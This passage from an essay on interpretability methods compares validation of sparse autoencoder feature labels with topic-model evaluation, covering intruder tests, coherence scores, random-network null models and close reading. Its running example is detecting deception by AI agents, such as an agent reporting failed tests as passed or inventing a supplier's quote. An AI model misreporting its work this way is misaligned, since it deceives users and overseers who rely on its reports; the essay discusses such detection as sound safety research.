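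Confirmation bias is harder to avoid. Shadrova recommends describing the word groups that would indicate a topic before running the analysis. With features, a team can give the passages to someone who doesn't know the hypothesis or which transcripts were deceptive. The labeller should also read the passages before seeing anyone else's label. One expert in Kim and colleagues' study read the models' labels first. For a feature labelled "missing", this expert found few matches in the passages and rejected the label, then looked more closely, noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and accepted it. The same expert reversed two other judgements in this way. The two experts who read the passages first showed no such effect.

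Three people can't prove much, but changing the order takes no extra work. Labelling by hand is slow. The experts needed about 0.8 minutes to judge the labels of one feature, so at that rate one person would need nearly 220 hours for all 16,384. Blind labelling is therefore practical for a shortlist but hardly for a whole SAE. It can also lose expertise, since a labeller from outside the field might never have heard of Lambek.

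Using several independent labellers helps too. On a scale from 0 to 1, each expert's results alone scored about 0.4 against the reference labels, and the three experts' combined results scored 0.62. Most of the improvement came from having more features checked by hand. Replacing the classifier's guesses with human judgements corrected a net 158 labels, while majority voting corrected nine. Three labellers cost three times as much, and if they all expect to find deception, their agreement is weak evidence that a label is correct.

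Teams can also score rival labels on the same passages. Suppose a team tests "deception" and "legal disputes" on 200 passages. On 160, both labels lead to the same prediction, which is right 150 times. On the other 40, they lead to opposite predictions, and "legal disputes" is right 28 times to 12 for "deception".

- "Deception": (150 + 12) / 200 = 81%
- "Legal disputes": (150 + 28) / 200 = 89%

The 81% score for "deception" looks good until someone tests the other label. The two scores differ only because of the 40 passages on which the labels disagree, such as a forged invoice or an honest quarrel over a fence, and "deception" is right on only 30% of these. The team should therefore look for passages on which rival labels disagree. Scoring another label is quick, but thinking of good rivals takes time, and a better label may exist that nobody has proposed.

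Finally, researchers can state predictions in advance. Karne treats every label as an implicit prediction, because a feature for a concept should be active however the text expresses it. A team could write down that its "deception" feature will be active in at least 80% of new transcripts where an agent reports failed tests as passed, and in at most 5% of those where the agent reports the failures truthfully. If the first figure is 30%, the label has failed. The team may rename the feature "concealment", but it then needs to make a new prediction and test it on new transcripts.

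*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability can help to evaluate models only if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is falsifiable if a targeted test could prove it wrong. In the paper's example, a program translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and makes the doctor a man. One neuron appears to be responsible. If all the doctors in the training data are men and all the men are doctors, the data fit the labels "doctor" and "male" for this neuron equally well. Only the first label would mean that the program infers gender from profession. Sentences about female doctors, or about men in other jobs, could distinguish the two labels.

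Lee and colleagues judge that none of four common families of methods meets all three standards. They give SAEs a "maybe" for falsifiability and for prediction, but a fail for reproducibility. These grades are their own judgement, though the fail fits the finding that SAEs trained with different seeds learn different features. Poor reproducibility is a serious weakness in a claim about how a model works, but it matters less to a team that only wants a detector.

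Advance predictions take more work than any other remedy here because each one needs fresh data. They are unnecessary if the team uses a label only to decide what to read next. They work only if the team reports every attempt. If a wrong label has a 5% chance of passing and the team tests 20 wrong labels, there is about a 64% chance that at least one passes (1 − 0.95²⁰).

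## What interpretability scores measure

Automated labelling gives every feature a score, and a high average score is often the main evidence that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has found meaningful features. Computer scientists once judged topic models by how well they fitted the text, and later by how often a topic's top words occurred together. Both measures predicted poorly whether people could make sense of the topics. SAE scores have a similar problem, because they can be almost as high when the network, or part of the SAE, is random rather than trained.

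### The word-intrusion test

Computer scientists used to judge a topic model mostly by how well it predicted new text. They fitted it to part of a collection and calculated the probability it gave to the words in the rest. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) also tested whether people found the topics meaningful.

"Reading Tea Leaves" (Chang et al., 2009) introduced a test of whether people can interpret a topic. People see the topic's five most probable words shuffled with an intruder, a word that is improbable in this topic but probable in another, and pick the word that doesn't belong. In "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", most people pick "apple". In "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire", they can only guess. A topic's score is the share of people who find the intruder, and guessing would give about 17%.

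Chang and colleagues fitted three types of topic model, with 50, 100 and 150 topics, to articles from the New York Times and Wikipedia. Eight paid workers judged each topic. The top words of one topic were "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight workers picked "taxis" as the word that did not belong, although the model had put it in the topic.

The correlated topic model usually predicted new text best but did worst in the tests with people. More generally, models that predicted better tended to have lower intrusion scores. Chang and colleagues suggest that the test may have been harder for the correlated model, since an intruder could come from a closely related topic. Even so, the results show that a good statistical fit doesn't guarantee meaningful topics.

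Schmidt's ships' logs illustrate a limit of the test. It uses only a topic's top five words, so a topic that mixed Atlantic shipping with Pacific whaling would probably pass if all five came from the Atlantic. Chang and colleagues ran a second test that was closer to how people use topics. Workers read the title and opening of an article, then tried to pick out the one topic of four that the model hadn't assigned to it. They did this easily for the article on the Lindy Hop, a dance, but not for the one on books, which touches on history, science and commerce.

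### Coherence scores

Asking people is slow and expensive, so computer scientists looked for a formula that would predict their answers. The most popular one, normalised pointwise mutual information or NPMI, measures how much more often two words occur near each other than they would by chance:

NPMI(a, b) = log[P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] / −log P(a, b)

P(a) is the share of short stretches of text that contain word a, and P(a, b) is the share that contain both words. Suppose "storm" and "hurricane" each occur in 1% of stretches and occur together in 0.1%. By chance they would occur together in only 0.01%, a tenth as often, so the top of the fraction is log 10. The bottom is log 1,000, because 1 stretch in 1,000 contains both words, and the result is 1/3. A topic's coherence score combines the results for all pairs of its top words.

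In 2014, Lau and others found that NPMI agreed fairly well with human judgements of the topic models then in use. Researchers then applied it to newer models based on neural networks. In *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021), Hoyle, Goel and colleagues examined 40 papers that introduced such models. All 40 claimed better coherence than earlier models, but none included a systematic human evaluation of the topics.

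Hoyle and colleagues then collected human judgements themselves, from at least 15 people per topic, for one classical model (an implementation of LDA) and two neural ones. A neural model called D-VAE scored clearly highest on NPMI. People did better on the intrusion test with D-VAE's topics but rated the LDA topics higher. The researchers also drew many pairs of 50-topic sets from their pool and compared each pair by formula and by human judgement. About one in five of the significant differences found by even the best formula did not appear in the human judgements.

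NPMI and human ratings disagree partly because NPMI is high for obscure words that always occur together. One topic began "inc 6mo earns otc rev qtr", abbreviations from company earnings reports. It had a very high NPMI of 0.56, but people rated it only 1.6 out of 3. A topic about Medicare, Medicaid and hospitals had an NPMI of only 0.13, but people rated it 2.8, and 96% of them spotted the intruder, an unrelated word added to the topic's word list.

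The human test could mislead too. Only 23% of people found the intruder in a topic that began "bedroom room bath taxes year market". The words seem unrelated unless you know that the New York Times prints property listings, which typically give the taxes and the number of weeks on the market. Hoyle and colleagues concluded that an evaluation has to consider who will read the topics and for what purpose.

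*Are Neural Topic Models Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2022) checked whether topics were stable and whether they matched categories that people had already assigned to the documents. The classical model did better than the newer neural ones on both measures. A decade of rising coherence scores had therefore not produced topics that were more stable or closer to human categories.

### Intruder tests for features

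Interpretability researchers have adapted the intrusion test to SAEs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, showed a judge four passages that activate a feature and one that doesn't, with some words marked in each. Each set of four came from the same tenth of the feature's range of activation strengths, and the test covered all ten tenths. A judge who picked the intruder at random would be right 20% of the time.

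The two researchers took the test themselves on 56 features of a small language model. They found the intruder 65% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the passages came from the strongest activations. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Scores from the language model Claude Sonnet 3.5 had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores.

The test covers weak activations, whereas Chang and colleagues' top-five test covered nothing equivalent. But like Tian and colleagues' sensitivity measure, it doesn't use labels, so it provides no evidence that a feature's label is right. A feature that is active on "coffin" and "coffeeshop" might score well because the judge can see the letters "coff" in every passage but one.

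In a variation, all five passages activated the feature, but one came from a different band of activation strength. If strength made no difference to what a feature means, the judge could only guess, and would be right about 20% of the time. With four passages from the top band and one from the bottom, a Llama model picked out the odd one 51% of the time. Paulo and Belrose concluded that most features can't be simple on/off indicators of a single concept.

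The intruder test is still in use. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies it to Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structure, and counts a feature as interpretable if the judge is right at least half the time. If the judge only had to do significantly better than chance, 61 of the 141 features tested would pass. About seven would pass by luck at the usual 5% level, so most of the 61 do group similar things together. The test does not show whether the network learned those groupings.

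### Random networks as a null model

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability researchers need to run a similar check by testing their whole method on a system known to lack what they are looking for.

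A null model is a version of the data or network from which the supposed structure has been removed. For a topic model, a scholar could shuffle the words among the documents and check how convincing the resulting topics look. For an SAE, researchers can replace the weights of the network it analyses with random numbers. A network with random weights hasn't learned anything, so if its features score as well as those of a trained network, a high score isn't evidence of learning.

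Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with the Pythia family of open models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained SAEs on several versions of each model:

- The ordinary trained model.
- The model as it was before training began.
- Two versions with new random weights of about the same size as the trained ones. One of these kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that the model first assigns to each token, and the other randomised them too.
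- A control, which was the trained model with meaningless input. Each time a token occurred, it got a fresh embedding of random noise, so "coffee" looked different to the model at every occurrence.

A Llama model labelled 100 features sampled from each SAE and then scored the labels, mainly by fuzzing, the test with marked tokens. In many settings, the features of random networks scored about as well as those of the trained network. The gap narrowed as the models grew. The control scored close to chance.

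The control did not score well, as it would have if the scorer accepted any plausible label. That rules out one explanation of the high scores and shows that they do measure whether a label predicts where a feature is active.

A random network passes because it treats the same token in much the same way each time. A feature in one of the random networks was active on "small", in passages about small dogs and small sizes. Another was active on "lat", in both the web address "latimes" and the surname Dovlatov. Such features are easy to label and score. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* pointed out that the hypothesis "activates on this token" is easy for a language model to predict.

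Some of the labels were poor. One feature's top passages contained "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but its label described nouns for "individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something".

### A measure that separated trained from random

Heap and colleagues expected the trained network to have more abstract features, so they measured how many different tokens activate each one. Let p_t be token t's share of a feature's total activation in its top passages. The token entropy is:

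H = −Σ_t p_t log₂ p_t

For a feature active only on "trainers", p is 1 for that token and H is 0. If "coffee" accounts for half of the activation and "espresso" and "cappuccino" for a quarter each, H = 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5. The more evenly the activation is spread over many tokens, the higher the entropy.

Features of the random networks had low entropy at every depth. In the trained network, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. The control also had high entropy, because its features were active on tokens that had nothing in common. Entropy therefore has to be read together with the label's score:

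| Network | Token entropy | Label scores |
|---|---|---|
| Control (noise as input) | High | Near chance |
| Random weights | Mostly low | Often high, but lower for features with higher entropy |
| Trained | Rises in later layers | Often high, including for some features with high entropy |

Only the trained network had features that were active on many different tokens and still fitted their labels. Heap and colleagues caution that entropy doesn't directly measure abstractness. A feature for a list of unrelated surnames would have high entropy without being abstract in any interesting sense.

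Entropy is still a quick check on a single label. The Llama feature labelled "references to coffee" was actually active on the token "coff", so its entropy would be close to zero. A feature for coffee in general should have higher entropy, so someone who looked at the number might have questioned the label. The check matters most in early layers. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, which covers 3.5 million features in five models, reports that features for a single word and its variants are concentrated in the first layer.

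Label scores also did not distinguish badly designed SAEs from standard ones. On one Pythia model, Heap and colleagues trained SAEs with very few features, only four of which could be active at once. These SAEs reproduced the model's activations much less accurately than the standard design, but their labels scored about the same.

### Partly random SAEs

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and made part of the SAE random instead. In three restricted versions, they fixed or limited either the directions or the encoder, which determines when each feature is active:

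- **Frozen Decoder.** The directions are random and never change. Only the encoder learns.
- **Soft-Frozen Decoder.** The directions start out random and can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting point.
- **Frozen Encoder.** The weights that determine when a feature is active are random. The SAE learns only the directions and how high the threshold for activity should be.

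If the usual tests measured how well an SAE has learned a network's features, the fully trained version should win easily. It mostly did not:

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (accuracy of predictions from labels) | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing (accuracy of a classifier using one feature) | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

For the interpretability test, GPT-4o-mini labelled 200 features and scored each label by detection on 100 passages. For the probing test, the researchers picked the one feature that best separated two classes, such as positive and negative reviews, and trained a simple classifier on it. Guessing scores 0.5 on both tests. For causal editing, they copied some feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A perfect edit would change the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan but leave its answer for the language as French.

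In the table, the partly random score for probing (0.69) comes from the Frozen Decoder, while the one for editing (0.73) comes from the Soft-Frozen Decoder. The Frozen Decoder scored only about 0.55 on editing. The Frozen Encoder did much worse on interpretability, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7.

The interpretability score depends on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. Two of the three versions have a trained encoder, so their high scores show that a feature can have a good label while its direction is mostly random, not that randomly chosen activation patterns look meaningful. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the direction, for example to strengthen a concept in the model, but less of a problem for someone who only wants to know when the feature is active.

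The Soft-Frozen version is also less random than it sounds, because its directions can turn partway towards a concept. A direction that starts at right angles to a concept can turn until their similarity is 0.6 and still meet the 0.8 rule. Korznikov and colleagues calculate only the chance of a direction getting all the way there. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, the chance that any of 73,728 random directions starts close enough to reach a given concept's direction is below 1 in 10³¹⁵. When the researchers tightened the rule to 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.3, the probing score fell from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68, so partial learning of the directions can't explain much of the result.

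The paper's claim that SAEs with random parts "match" fully trained ones is a little generous. Across two models and three layers, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, and they were better at reconstructing the activations in all 30. But the differences on probing and editing were often small, and an SAE with random parts should not score close to a fully trained one if a high score is to count as proof of learning.

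Chance probably raises the random versions' probing scores because the test picks the best of tens of thousands of features, as in the search for one feature among a million.

### Recovering known features

Nobody has a list of the features that a real language model uses, so researchers can't check an SAE's features against one. Korznikov and colleagues therefore made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space. About 20 directions were active in each example, at varying strengths. They set the SAEs to use the right number of features and the right number active at once, which researchers don't know for a real network.

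In the more realistic version, a few directions were common and most were rare. All four SAE designs reproduced the activations fairly well, explaining about 71% of the variance. But three of them (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and nearly all of those were among the most common.

Both figures can be true because, by a rough calculation from the researchers' frequencies, the most common 8% of directions account for about 55% of all activity. An SAE can therefore explain much of the variance with a small share of the true directions, and explain some of the rest with directions that match no single true one. If a language model rarely deceives anyone, a feature for the act of deceiving would be rare too, so good reconstruction would be little reason to expect the SAE to contain it.

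The fourth design, TopK, recovered 43%. In an easier version, where every direction was equally common, it recovered 99.9%, while BatchTopK found three directions out of 3,200. TopK allows the same number of active features for every input. Korznikov and colleagues think this strict limit leaves less room for wrong solutions that fit equally well. TopK's advantage didn't carry over to real activations, where partly random versions of it were again competitive with the fully trained one.

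The result depends on the number of directions per dimension. Heap and colleagues ran a similar test with 512 directions in 256 dimensions, and a standard SAE with the right sparsity penalty recovered the directions almost perfectly. Korznikov and colleagues used 32 directions per dimension instead of two. They chose this ratio to match the sizes of SAEs in practice, but nobody knows how many features a real network represents. Their artificial features were also independent of one another, unlike concepts in language. On a separate benchmark with correlated features, TopK again did best and the other three recovered the true features poorly.

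### How much a passed test should change a belief

The results for random networks and partly random SAEs can be put in terms of probability. Suppose that someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a feature is real, meaning that it reflects something the network has learned. The feature then passes a test that 90% of real features pass and 80% of null features pass as well. These figures are invented. The ratio of the two pass rates, called the likelihood ratio, shows how much the result should change the odds:

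odds after = odds before × (pass rate of real features / pass rate of null features)

odds after = 1 × (0.90 / 0.80) = 1.125

Odds of 1.125 to 1 equal a probability of 1.125 / 2.125, or about 53%. The test has barely changed the probability, even though the feature passed and a 90% pass rate sounds good. If only 10% of null features passed, the ratio would be 9 and the probability would rise to 90%. Without a null model, a researcher knows the 90% pass rate but not the rate for null features, and so can't calculate the ratio.

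Even passing five independent tests of this kind would raise the probability to only about 64%, and real tests are rarely independent. Failing is more informative in this example, since 10% of real features and 20% of null ones fail. Failing a single test would halve the odds and lower the probability to 33%.

The scores of 0.90 and 0.87 in the papers are average accuracies, but the formula requires pass rates. Sets of features with the same average can have very different pass rates. If every feature scored 0.87, none would pass a threshold of 0.9. If 82% of features scored 0.95 and the rest 0.5, the average would also be about 0.87, but 82% would pass. To get a likelihood ratio, researchers have to choose a threshold and count how many features from the trained system and from the null model reach it.

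The ratio also depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is only that a label describes when a feature is active, the right comparison is with wrong labels, such as those taken from other features. If 90% of right labels and 5% of wrong ones pass, the ratio is 18, and a pass raises a 50% belief that the label is right to about 95%. The same score can therefore be good evidence that a label fits but almost no evidence that the network learned the concept.

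### What the null results leave standing

Heap and colleagues argue that random networks may preserve real structure in text. If an input x is a mixture of a few ingredients z, then x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions of the ingredients. A random layer multiplies x by a matrix W, which gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes only the directions, so an SAE can still find the ingredients and their amounts. On this view, a feature for "small" in a random network is a correct finding about the text, and its label's high score is justified.

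This reply supports the labels, but not the conclusions about the network that researchers usually want to draw from them. It may also be incomplete. Heap and colleagues passed pure noise through a small random network and found that the output looked sparser than the input, so random layers may also create some of the apparent structure. They leave open which effect matters more.

An average score also doesn't discredit any particular feature. A trained network could have thousands of single-token features that a random network would have too, plus a few hundred that only training could produce, and the average would hardly reflect the difference. Heap and colleagues say they don't claim that SAEs learn nothing beyond what random networks contain, and Korznikov and colleagues call their work a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

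Some comparisons do distinguish trained networks from random ones. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, included a version of their one-layer model with random weights. They found many single-token features in it, but they couldn't make sense of most of the others, and label scores were clearly higher for the trained model. In earlier work on chess, which Heap and colleagues discuss, SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suspect that language is a harder case because single words already carry so much meaning.

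To test a single important feature, such as one labelled "deception", a team can randomise the network's weights, train an SAE on the result, and look for the feature that best separates deceptive from honest transcripts. If that feature does nearly as well as the team's own, the two sets of transcripts probably differ in their wording, and the team needs matched passages that differ only in whether they contain deception. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists other null models for narrower questions, such as a network with only some layers randomised or one saved partway through training. For example, a comparison with the model before its final stage of training could show whether the feature depends on that stage.

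*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls passing a test against random networks "a low bar". A feature that scores higher than all of them has probably captured something the network learned, but the labels "deception", "legal disputes" and "keeping information private" might all describe it about equally well.

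## Distant reading, close reading and what counts as evidence

A team often can't determine from a good score whether a feature's label should be "deception", "legal disputes" or "keeping information private". Someone has to read the passages, but there are usually far too many to read. Literary scholars have the same difficulty with novels, and for more than twenty years they have argued about what anyone can claim about books nobody has read.

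### Moretti's case for not reading

The term "distant reading" comes from the literary historian Franco Moretti. In *Conjectures on World Literature* (2000), he argued that close reading "necessarily depends on an extremely small canon", because people put so much work into single texts only if they think very few texts matter. He wanted scholars to learn "how not to read". Distance would let them study things much smaller than a text, such as a plot device, or much larger, such as a genre.

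Moretti first imagined distant reading as a history of world literature pieced together from other scholars' studies, which did not need a computer. By 2003, in *Graphs, Maps, Trees*, he was proposing abstract models borrowed from quantitative history, geography and evolutionary theory, and topic models suited this programme well.

The argument that some collections are too large to read closely is hard to dispute. Aurnhammer, Cuppen and colleagues (2019), in *Manual Annotation of Unsupervised Models*, cite an estimate that one person would need twenty thousand years to read the books Google has scanned. Some facts are also visible only across many texts. Nobody could have seen the language of evidence decline over decades by reading ten articles from PMLA.

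A summary also hides detail. In *The utility of topic modelling for discourse studies*, Brookes and McEnery (2019) compared a topic model of patients' feedback with a traditional discourse analysis. The topics were only sometimes coherent, while the discourse analysis was consistently more nuanced and closer to what the patients had written.

In practice, scholars have usually combined distant and close reading. Aurnhammer and colleagues point out that one of Moretti's early distant readings, of 108 detective stories, relied on a graduate seminar whose members read the stories and noted the clues. Their disagreement is about how much someone has to read before a summary can support a claim.

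### Labels from word lists and labels from texts

Gillings and Hardie (2023), in *The interpretation of topic models for scholarly analysis*, compared two ways of labelling topics from a collection of news articles. They first used what they call "eyeballing", the usual quick and unsystematic look at a topic's top words, and then close reading of sampled texts. Close reading gave more detailed and more accurate labels.

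According to Shadrova, only one topic, about wind farms in Scotland, had the same label after close reading as the one based on its words. The label "farming and agriculture" became "environmentally-friendly shopping", a different subject. "Labour and Conservative" became "Labour leadership race", so the first label was merely too broad.

Gillings and Hardie also fitted one model with stopwords and one without. Stopwords are very common words, such as "the" and "of", that most people remove because they would otherwise fill the top of every list. Removing them drastically changed the outcome, so a scholar who deletes them as routine cleaning has already influenced the labels. Standard stopword lists can even include "not", as Allen and Murdock note in *LDA Topic Modeling*, their essay for historians and philosophers of science.

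The labels also depended considerably on the analysts' specialist knowledge. A language model used to label features has some information about most subjects, but it may lack the context to identify an odd string in an agent's log as the name of the company's own test environment.

Gillings and Jaworska (2025), in *How humans and machines identify discourse topics*, compared four ways of labelling topics. Their corpus, ten companies' sustainability reports totalling 98,277 words, was small enough to read in full. They fitted a topic model with ten topics and took the top ten words of each. Two labellers used each method, and the researchers rated how similar each pair of labels was, from 1 (almost the same) to 3 (quite or completely different).

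| Labellers | What they saw | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Claude | The word lists | 1.3 |
| Two people, eyeballing | The word lists | 1.7 |
| Two people, close reading | The ten reports | 1.8 |
| Two people, concordance | Up to 100 short extracts for each word | 2.2 |

The language models agreed most, partly because their labels were general. Eight of their 20 labels contained "sustainable" or "sustainability", which does little to identify a topic in a collection of sustainability reports. Gillings and Jaworska warn that agreement between labellers is a sign of reliability but doesn't make a label valid.

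Surprisingly, people disagreed most when they had extracts to read. This may be partly because the extracts covered every use of a word, including uses that the model had assigned to other topics. Two people used each method, so the ranking is only a rough guide. The close readers' score is also not quite comparable with the others, because they made up their own topics and the researchers then paired those topics.

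Both close readers listed diversity among the ten main topics of the reports, but none of the other six labellers did, because the topic model had no such topic. Better labelling could not have fixed this. Gillings and Jaworska acknowledge that splitting the reports into sections before fitting the model might have, but someone would first have to notice that the topic was missing.

Aurnhammer and colleagues found another kind of gap, between a model's topics and the classes human readers chose. Two of them read 449 comments from an online discussion about whether the Democrats should nominate a celebrity for president in 2020, and sorted them into 15 classes. They then paired each topic in a topic model with the class it fitted best. With six topics, the model's classes matched the readers' for 29% of comments. When they adjusted for class size, the best model had 23 topics and matched 13%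 of the time, compared with 6% for random labels.

Even these figures overstate the topic model's performance, since the random labels were not paired with the best-fitting class. Some of the classes described what a comment did in the conversation, such as making a joke or conceding a point. A comment like "I'll concede that that's an excellent point" could appear in a discussion of anything. The researchers think that probably only close reading can identify such comments. Topic-based labels have the same difficulty with acts of deception.

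### Discovery and evidence

One defence of topic models is that they only have to suggest ideas. *Words Alone* quotes Trevor Owens, a writer on digital history: "anything goes in the generative world of discovery". If a strange list of words gives a historian an idea that she then supports with evidence from letters and account books, it doesn't matter whether the list was coherent, because that evidence doesn't depend on where the idea came from.

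Schmidt accepts part of this. He even suggests that topic models could have a useful placebo effect, because scholars who feel they have explored thousands of texts may dare to ask bigger questions. But he also compares a poorly supervised algorithm to a bad research assistant, who occasionally notices something profound but otherwise produces tedious or misleading results. Following up false leads takes time. He thinks the problems are worst, though, when someone presents a topic model as evidence in a talk, a blog post or a book.

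The two uses are easy to confuse in print. Shadrova complains that scholars often publish topic models as "exploratory" or as a new perspective on the data, and that later studies don't seem to confirm or refute the results. In quantitative fields, researchers rarely publish an exploration on its own. Shadrova fears that such findings enter the literature as explorations and that other scholars come to treat them as established. This is her impression of the field, since she doesn't count how often it happens, but the risk is real because a reader who finds a labelled chart in a journal may well cite it without mentioning that it was exploratory.

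Shadrova makes an exception for one study by Block and Newman. They used a topic model of history abstracts to answer the charge that certain journals covered too narrow a range of subjects. They only needed to show that the topics were diverse, so their argument didn't depend on any single label. She also mentions legal researchers who used a topic model only to find words connected with areas of law, then built their categories from their own knowledge of the subject.

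### Da's attack and the replies to it

In 2019 the literary scholar Nan Z. Da attacked computational literary studies in the journal *Critical Inquiry*. After re-examining several published studies, she argued that their only robust findings were obvious ones. She wrote that topic models are "extremely sensitive to parametricization, prone to overfitting" and fairly unstable, meaning that the topics change with the settings and may reflect chance features of one collection of texts.

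The best reply to the charge of instability is that a finding can be more stable than the topics behind it. Goldstone and Underwood's two models of PMLA divided the articles differently, but both showed the language of evidence declining. Obvious findings are also useful as a test, because a method that can't recover what specialists already know shouldn't be trusted on anything else. Neither reply defends a surprising claim about one topic in one model, which is the kind of claim most vulnerable to Da's argument.

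Allen and Murdock blame much of the trouble on how scholars present their models. Many show only the topics that are easy to read. One study of a philosophy journal set aside 47 of its 200 topics as "jargon", and a study of the *British Medical Journal* kept 73 of 100. The researchers had reasons for leaving topics out, but doing so makes the models look more interpretable than they are.

A short list of top words leaves out most of a topic's probability. In Allen and Murdock's model of 665 books that Charles Darwin read, a typical topic needed 500 to 600 words to account for half of its probability. They avoided labels by measuring how the whole mixture of topics changed as Darwin went from book to book, counting unreadable topics as much as the others. This method avoids wrong labels, but it can show only how much his reading changed, not what he was interested in.

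In *Interpretable Outputs*, Dobson (2021) takes up Da's point about instability and asks what scholars should publish so that readers can judge a result. He criticises Blei's well-known word lists from *Science* for giving the words in order without their probabilities. A reader can't tell whether the top word is ten times as probable as the fifteenth or only slightly more.

Dobson also shows that a classifier can score well even when it relies on errors in the data. He trained one to sort early English texts into ballads, prayers and songs, and it was right 92.3% of the time. When he checked which words it relied on, he found that the strongest sign of a ballad was "pdf". The files contained comments marking the scanned pages, and some of those comments had ended up in the text, mostly in the ballads.

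The classifier also found only 41% of the ballads, but this hardly affected the overall score because only 116 of the 2,000 test texts were ballads. Dobson could find the "pdf" error because his software kept a list of the words. He also discusses a more compact format that replaces each word with a number and can't convert it back. Even if a scholar shared such a model openly, nobody could see what it had learned from.

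### Validation for a particular use

In *Text as Data* (2013), the political scientists Justin Grimmer and Brandon Stewart argued that every quantitative model of language is wrong but some are useful, and that no method is best for every task. Researchers therefore have to validate a model for each new use. For example, a topic model that helps readers find articles about health needs separate validation before researchers use it to measure how much attention newspapers pay to health.

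Luwei Ying, Jacob Montgomery and Stewart later designed tests for topic labels. In one, people read a document and choose which of several labels fits it best. This tests the label itself, whereas the word-intrusion test only shows whether a topic's top words belong together.

Validation can also lead researchers to give up the topic model, as in a project described in Pew Research Center's *Are topic models reliable or useful?* (2021). The researchers switched to keyword lists, checked them against responses they had labelled by hand, and could then measure 30 subjects instead of 23. For a study of activism on Twitter, they read a sample of tweets, wrote six keyword lists, tested them on another sample and applied them to more than a million tweets, all within a day. Once they knew what they were looking for, keyword lists, which were simple and had errors they could count, were more useful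 than a topic model.

Kenny Peng and colleagues similarly argued in 2025 that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are good for discovering unknown concepts but less good for acting on known ones. A team that wants to detect a known kind of request can collect examples and train a probe, which often does better than a single SAE feature. If the team doesn't know what distinguishes two sets of transcripts, it has no examples to train on, but an SAE can provide thousands of candidate concepts.

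This division explains much of the mixed evidence on SAEs, but a concept is no longer unknown once a team has discovered it. If a team finds a feature that seems to track flattery, it can then test that feature against labelled examples like any other detector. Deception was a known concept from the start, but labelled examples of real deception are scarce, which limits both probes and SAE features.

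### Reading a model from a distance

Researchers usually examine a feature on a dashboard, a page showing its label, the passages that activate it most strongly and a chart of how often it activates at each strength. A team may also chart the activity of several labelled features across a transcript. Both are distant readings of a model. They can show patterns no person could find by reading, such as a slight rise in a feature's activity across thousands of transcripts after a change in training.

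Labels for a neural network's features can mislead in the same way as labels for topics. Allen and Murdock fitted 80 topics to 881 of Thomas Jefferson's letters. One topic's word list began "honor, respect, obedient, humble, servant", which a reader might label "deference". The topic was most prominent in letters that Jefferson wrote to foreign diplomats as secretary of state, where such phrases were customary. Allen and Murdock therefore prefer to think of topics as contexts of writing. Similarly, a feature could be active whenever an agent writes its final report to a user, and be labelled "honesty" because such reports are full of words like "verified" and "complete".

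Close reading would mean reading whole transcripts and looking at weak activations as well as strong ones. Short passages are not enough to identify a concept like deception. Suppose an agent notes on page 12 of a transcript that a supplier's price is its own guess, then tells the user on page 240 that the supplier quoted that price. Each passage looks innocent on its own, and a labelling model that processes 32 tokens at a time can't detect the deception because it never compares the two.

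Aurnhammer and colleagues did their reading before fitting the topic model, so the topics could not influence which classes they saw. A safety team could do the same by reading a random sample of transcripts before opening the dashboard. The readers might then notice behaviour that the SAE has no feature for, as the close readers of the sustainability reports noticed diversity.

How much reading is enough depends on the claim. Say a team has 10,000 transcripts, and a "deception" feature flags 200 of them. People read all 200 and find deception in 60. They also read 200 transcripts chosen at random from the other 9,800 and find none. This sounds reassuring, but when nothing turns up in n random cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level:

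- Highest plausible rate in the unflagged transcripts: 3/200 = 1.5%
- Deceptive transcripts the feature may have missed: 1.5% of 9,800 = 147
- Lowest plausible recall: 60/(60 + 147) = 29%

The feature might have caught every case of deception, or fewer than a third of them. To show that it missed no more than about 15 cases, the team would have to read roughly 2,000 unflagged transcripts and find no deception. That much reading would be justified for an important claim, but excessive if the feature only helps engineers find examples.

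Close reading gives less direct evidence about a feature than about a topic. A historian who reads the articles behind a topic is reading what the topic summarises, whereas a feature summarises activations, and a transcript shows only what the model read and wrote. In Hollinsworth and colleagues' experiments, two models gave the same denial and only one was lying. Close reading could not have distinguished the denials. The researchers knew which was the lie because they knew how each model had been trained. Reading transcripts can show that a label is wrong, but for some acts the team also needs facts from outside the text.

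### Who can contest a finding

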